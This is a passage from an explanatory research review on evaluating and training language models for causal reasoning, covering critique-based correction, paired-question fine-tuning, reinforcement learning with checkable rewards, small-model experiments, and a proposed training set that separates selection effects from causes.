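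No one appears to have tested this exact prompt, but there is evidence about some of its parts. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose labelling a claim as an association, an intervention or a prescription before testing it. A prescription recommends an action, so it needs more support than a claim about an intervention. For example, a grant may help firms survive and still cost too much to recommend. They describe a format for recording reasoning but don't report whether using it improves answers.

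Drawing the diagram first helps some models and harms others. When Chang and Geng required a diagram before the conclusion, accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.4 for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.0 for GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost no room to improve and didn't change. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by 11.7 points, apparently because it drew the diagram but didn't use it. Yu and Zhou tried a stricter format that required models to list every arrow and write the intervention as do(X = value), but models still did worse when symbols replaced familiar names.

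Telling a model how the data arose may help. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) tested this on the task of predicting a customer's star rating from the text of a product review. Some customers choose a rating first and then write a review to explain it. For those reviews, a prompt describing this order raised GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 14 points over a standard prompt. A prompt describing the opposite order didn't always help with reviews written that way. The task involved no selection condition, so the result only suggests that stating the selection rule is worth trying.

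Letting a model write and run code modestly improved scores on Berkson's paradox in CausalPitfalls. But a program can count only the cases in its data. Given a list of survivors, it will correctly calculate that 82% were bold, and the model still has to identify that this figure doesn't answer the founder's question.

### Criticising the reasoning

A model can also get a causal question right for the wrong reason. If it always treats a correlation as a causal effect, it will be right when the two happen to match, and training that rewards only the answer will then reinforce the bad reasoning. Chang and Geng call this Reward Entrenchment, and propose Epistemic Regret Minimization (ERM) to prevent it. ERM checks the model's written reasoning for causal flaws, such as an overlooked confounder or an observation treated as an intervention, and prompts the model to try again.

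They tested it on the 1,360 CausalT5k questions used to measure rung collapse. Whenever a model got a question wrong, they either asked "Are you sure?" or gave it a causal critique. The table shows how many of the wrong answers each model corrected:

| Model | "Are you sure?" | Causal critique |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.8% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.2% | 96.6% |
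| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24.5% | 77.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only 12 wrong answers, so its apparent decline means little. The gains for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 are large, but the critique in this experiment drew on the benchmark's own explanation and told the model its answer was wrong, which gives away the correct answer to a yes-or-no question.

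Choosing only cases that a model got wrong also imposes a selection condition. The model would get some of them right on a second attempt anyway, through regression to the mean, so the correction rate should be compared with the success rate of another kind of second attempt.

Chang and Geng ran a better comparison on more cases, with a control critique that matched the causal critique's length and framing but used no causal vocabulary. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 58.7% of its mistakes after the causal critique, 52.8% after the control and 5.2% after "Are you sure?". GPT-5.2 corrected 69.9%, 74.5% and 52.6%, respectively. Most of the advantage over "Are you sure?" therefore came from receiving a detailed critique, whether or not it was causal. The causal content helped GPT-4 Turbo a little and had no clear benefit for GPT-5.2.

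In another test, a judge model wrote the critique without knowing the right answer, and nobody told the model being tested that it was wrong. GPT-4 Turbo then corrected 55.9% of its mistakes, compared with 34.5% when the critique had no causal vocabulary. This is better evidence that the causal content matters, at least for GPT-4 Turbo.

ERM corrected more mistakes than other ways of using extra computing time. Of 170 mistakes by GPT-4 Turbo, ERM corrected 64.1% (in a separate run from the one in the table), compared with 52.9% for asking "Are you sure?", 30.8% for taking the most common of several answers, and 14.8% for having the model revise its own answer. If a model tends to make the same mistake each time, its most common answer will usually contain that mistake.

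Outside an experiment, nobody knows which answers need correcting. Telling models they were wrong in the critique also turned 8% of GPT-5.2's right answers into wrong ones. GPT-5.2 had 50 wrong answers and 1,310 right ones, so if the same rates held, criticising every answer this way would correct about 39 and turn about 105 right answers into wrong ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, it would correct about 154 and turn about 6 right answers into wrong ones. When critiques were written without the right answer and didn't tell the model it was wrong, no right answers became wrong in about 300 tests.

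That last result doesn't rule out overcorrection. The right answer to these questions is "no", and a critique that lists possible confounders is unlikely to make a model change a "no" to a "yes". But it might well make a model reject a causal claim supported by a lottery. To check, a tester would need to criticise correct answers about valid causal claims.

ERM may also improve the written reasoning more than the answers. In an experiment on 466 cases that GPT-4o had got wrong, Chang and Geng compared a sound version of the method with a deliberately faulty one. A judge model found rung collapse in 10.3% of cases with the sound version and 60.3% with the faulty one, but accuracy differed by only 7.7 percentage points. Judge models also wrote the critiques, so some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4o writing what the judge looked for.

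Chang and Geng hope to use such critiques as a reward in training, but so far they have tried this only in a simulation. In it, two variables shared a hidden cause and neither affected the other. A learner rewarded only for outcomes became 99% confident in a false causal link between them. Another learner, which also recorded the results of interventions, reduced its confidence in the link to 1% within about 50 rounds. The second learner had better evidence as well as a different reward, so the simulation mainly shows the value of experiments.

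### Training on two versions of a question

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights using further examples. Yu (2026), in *Vernier*, fine-tuned models on 1,500 CLadder questions, each in one version with familiar names and another with symbols such as X1. The answer was the same in both, so training penalised wrong answers to either version and any disagreement between them. If p and q are the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to the two versions, the penalty for disagreement is:

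½ Σ p log(p/q) + ½ Σ q log(q/p), summing over yes and no.

The penalty is zero when the probabilities match. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% in one version and 60% in the other, it is about 0.27. These are the results on 200 new questions:

| Model | Familiar names, before and after | Symbols, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5%, 86.8% | 54.5%, 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5%, 95.5% | 58.0%, 95.0% |
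| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0%, 94.5% | 51.5%, 94.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.0%, 98.0% | 56.5%, 99.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 58.5%, 55.0% | 54.0%, 55.0% |

Training made Phi-3-mini equally bad at both versions, which would look like success if only the gap between them were measured. Mistral 7B did best on causal questions, but its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 52.5% to 16.0%. Slower training preserved most of its mathematical ability but left its causal scores at about 60%.

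The paired questions mattered more than the penalty for disagreement. Training Qwen2.5-7B on familiar names alone raised its scores to 85.0% with those names but only 75.5% with symbols. Training it on both versions without the penalty raised its scores to 88.5% with names and 87.5% with symbols.

The improvement carried over only partly to other tests. On CRASS, a set of counterfactual questions, replacing the names lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 35.0 percentage points before the training and by 23.7 after it. On e-CARE, another causal test, the drop shrank only from 20.7 points to 18.7. The high CLadder scores may therefore partly reflect practice with CLadder's style of question.

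Vernier addresses models' habit of answering from familiar names, but it doesn't teach them the difference between a selection condition and a cause. A model could give the same answer about "bold" firms and "X1" firms and be wrong both times. To learn the difference, a model also needs pairs of stories in which a small change to the story changes the answer.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

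In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The trainer needs to know the right answers to reward them, which is difficult for real causal questions. In a simulated world, however, a program can make the intervention and record the result.

In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write such programs, adding one variable at a time. They asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, what would happen if a variable changed, then fine-tuned it on the solutions that matched the program's result. The model usually had to predict every variable in the program to be right, so a lucky guess about one wasn't enough.

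The model's accuracy rose from 14.7% to 39.2% on new programs whose variables had meaningless names, and from 18.3% to 31.1% on medical programs, which weren't in its training. GPT-5.5 scored 44.7% and 60.9%, respectively, without this training. Training on programs also helped with questions in ordinary language more than training directly on ordinary language did. Training on programs and then on ordinary language worked best.

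In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) compared five training methods on a 14-billion-parameter model. The questions covered seven kinds of causal calculation, and each prompt described the causal diagram and gave the probabilities. The best method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. The table compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions. Scores in the "before" column were measured after a short round of preparatory fine-tuning.

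| Test questions | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.0% | 70.2% | 93.5% |
| Confounder needs adjustment | 39.2% | 53.9% | 86.5% |
| Two irrelevant facts added | 50.1% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| Two necessary facts removed | 51.9% | 54.4% | 86.5% |

OpenAI's o3, from 2025, scored 55.4% on the standard questions. Removing the sentence that named the type of calculation lowered the fine-tuned model's score by 30.7 percentage points, but lowered the scores of models trained with the two reinforcement learning methods by only 3.2 points on average. This suggests that the fine-tuned model had relied on that sentence to choose a procedure.

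The questions with missing facts are the most relevant to selection, because the correct answer was that the information was insufficient. However, only these prompts included that answer as an option, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100% on these questions. To show good judgment, a model would also need to reject that option when the facts were sufficient. None of the seven calculations involved a filter on which cases entered the data.

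Reinforcement learning may also fail if the model is too weak before training. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, trained models of three sizes on questions that supplied a complete causal diagram and all its probabilities. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on questions about associations and interventions. It also reduced reasoning errors, a category that includes treating an intervention as an observation. The 3-billion-parameter model rarely got a calculation right, and training led it to guess instead of calculating. On counterfactual questions, reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning at every size.

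Even when a model's answers improve, they may depend little on its written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers on general reasoning tasks didn't ensure that a model's answer depended on its reasoning, or that a reader could check the reasoning. The same problem could affect a model rewarded for causal answers.

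### When observations override experiments

Researchers can also control everything a model learns by training it from scratch. In an early example, called axiomatic training, Vashishtha and colleagues (2024) showed small models many symbolic examples of causal rules, such as the rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Xun (2026) reports in *Evidence-Type Competition* that those models could apply the rules to more complex diagrams than the ones they had trained on. One of the rules, d-separation, determines which variables in a diagram are independent once others are known. It is relevant to selection because it covers colliders, but applying a rule to a diagram is easier than finding the collider in a story.

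Xun asked whether a model would learn the direction of an effect from the results of interventions. The test used 50 simulated worlds in which correlation and effect had opposite signs. For example, sicker patients might get larger doses of a drug that works. Here is a simplified version, in which Z is severity, X is dose, Y is recovery, and Z and U are independent with a variance of 1:

X = 0.9Z + 0.44U

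Y = X − 2Z

Raising the dose by 1 improves recovery by 1, and each extra point of severity lowers recovery by 2. In the hospital's records, patients who got a dose 1 higher are also 0.9 points sicker on average, so their recovery is lower by 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. Severity is a hidden confounder here, so the experiment gives direct evidence about rung collapse but only indirect evidence about selection.

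The model had about 26 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and a vocabulary of 41 symbols. Each prompt contained a few records from one world, and the model had to predict what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. Xun first included only observational records in the prompts and varied the share of interventional examples in training from none to all. A larger share made the model's predictions respond more strongly to X but did not correct their direction. The model got the direction right in 50% of worlds when training included no interventional examples, which Xun attributes to chance, and in 40% when all the training examples were interventional.

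Xun then trained models only on interventional examples and varied the records in the prompt:

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 7 worlds | 14 worlds | 29 worlds |
| Observational and interventional | 18 worlds | 13 worlds | 19 worlds |
| Interventional | 41 worlds | 5 worlds | 4 worlds |

Observational records alone can't reveal the direction when the confounder is hidden, which makes the contrast between 41 and 7 less surprising. Even a perfect reader of the interventional records would get about 9% of directions wrong by chance, so 4 wrong answers out of 50 are no more than expected.

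The middle row is more informative because the model often followed the correlation even though those prompts included interventional records. Doubling the interventional records from two to four left all three counts unchanged, so a shortage of records doesn't seem to be the reason.

Erasing the observational records from the prompt did help. Without retraining, the model then got the direction of the effect right in 7 of 9 worlds. Its average estimate rose from −0.09 to 0.56 times the true effect, though the first figure covers all 50 worlds and the second only these nine. A comparison across 37 worlds supports the result. The model got the direction right in 31 of them with one observational record in the prompt, 22 with two and 17 with four.

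The observations might have harmed the answers only by making the prompt longer. To check this, Xun kept the four observational records in the prompt but changed their values. In 33 worlds, the model answered correctly 16 times with the real records, 20 times with the values scrambled, 21 times with records from another world, and 25 times with every value set to zero. The values therefore caused much of the harm, and they caused the most when they contained the misleading correlation.

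### What a small model can show

Xun's experiment shows that a language model can follow a correlation in a prompt even when it is able to use the experimental evidence in the same prompt. Because Xun wrote the simulated worlds, we know for certain what the right answers are and what the model had seen in training. That certainty isn't possible with a large commercial model.

Xun's experiment doesn't show that large models behave the same way. Their training data covers randomised trials, and they can reason in words before they answer. Even within Xun's setup, the results changed with size. Like the small model, a model with 0.93 billion parameters got the direction wrong more often with both kinds of record (14 of 44 worlds) than with interventional records alone (3 of 50). But with interventional records alone, it got the direction right in only 14 worlds and predicted little or no effect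 in the other 33. The worlds it got wrong were also mostly different from the ones the small model got wrong.

Anyone can run a similar test on a large model. One prompt would describe a randomised trial in which a drug helped. A second would describe the same trial and add hospital records in which patients on the drug did worse because doctors gave it to the sickest. The large model would be repeating the small model's mistake if the added records made it advise against the drug. But deleting observational records would be a poor general remedy, since they may reveal rare side effects that a trial was too small to detect.

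Xun also found that every effect in the training worlds was positive, which biased the models towards positive answers. On 50 confounded problems adapted from CLadder, they gave the wrong direction for 24 or 25 of the 27 negative effects. After Xun retrained them on a mixture of positive and negative effects, the model trained only on interventional records identified the direction much more accurately in worlds like those in its training, but it still leaned towards positive effects on CLadder. A training set for selection conditions could create a similar bias by teaching a model to always answer that the figures are not enough to answer the question.

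### A training set of pairs

No published study appears to have trained a model on pairs designed to separate selection conditions from causes. The pairs should make it impossible to succeed either by accepting every causal claim or by rejecting every one. Suppose 1,000 people study for an exam, half of them use flashcards, and 200 pass. The model has to judge whether using flashcards would make a learner more likely to pass:

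| Who used flashcards | Flashcard users among the 200 who passed | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each learner chose | 120 | The information doesn't settle it |
| Each learner chose | 80 | The information doesn't settle it |
| Researchers drew lots | 120 | Yes |
| Researchers drew lots | 80 | No |

A model that always answers that the information doesn't settle the question gets two of the four answers right. So does a model that ignores how people came to use flashcards and relies on the figures. If training rewards a model only when all four answers are right, neither strategy is rewarded. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 68% on CausalT5k but accepted only 40% of the valid claims, so if each valid claim had been paired with another case, it could have got at most 40% of the pairs right.

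A program could generate thousands of these sets, but it shouldn't take the right answer directly from the simulated world. Flashcards might really help in that world even though the prompt doesn't contain enough information to show it. The program should instead look for two worlds that fit the prompt and have different effects. With 120 flashcard users among those who passed, 24% of users and 16% of the others passed. Flashcards could have caused the whole gap. Or they could do nothing, if keen learners pass 30% of the time and the rest 10%, and 70% of users are keen but only 30% of the others:

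0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.24

0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.16

Both worlds fit the prompt, so it doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. Drawing lots makes the second world very unlikely, because about half of each group would then be keen.

The training set also needs questions where the figure for the selected group is the right answer, such as what share of those who passed used flashcards. Some stories should contain harmless filters, some should mention a lottery for something irrelevant, and some should report a trial alongside observations that point the other way. Each set could appear with invented names, as in Vernier, so that a model can't rely on what it has already learned about flashcards.

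A weak model may almost never get a whole set right, leaving it almost no rewards to learn from. The trainer could begin by rewarding single answers on simple stories and move to whole sets later. Astorga and colleagues found that gradually increasing the difficulty worked better than training only on easy problems or only on hard ones.

### Telling learning from a habit of caution

Suppose a model makes false causal claims on 40% of the prompts that don't support a causal claim, and rejects 20% of valid claims. One training method changes these rates to 10% and 50%, and another changes them to 10% and 15%. Both methods reduce false claims equally, but the first mostly makes the model more cautious, and only the second makes it better at telling which prompts support a causal claim.

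The test prompts must also differ from the training data in ways that matter. Chen and colleagues' tests are a useful starting point because they reworded the questions, removed hints about the type of calculation, and added or removed facts. For selection, the tester should also keep whole kinds of filter, and some valid study designs, out of the training data. A model trained on exam results and surviving firms could then be tested on hospital admissions or police stops. If the model accepts lotteries but rejects an experiment that assigns people by the last digit of a random number, it has probably learned to look for the word "lots".

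A control model trained on the same stories, with the same answers shuffled among them, would help show what the pairs contributed. If it improved as much as the model trained on the correct answers, the improvement probably came from learning the format.

Some tests should ask for advice in free text, because a model might choose the right option for the flashcards and still tell a founder to copy the survivors. Models in CausalT5k similarly named a flaw and then ignored it. The tester should also check ordinary skills before and after training, given what happened to Mistral 7B's mathematics.
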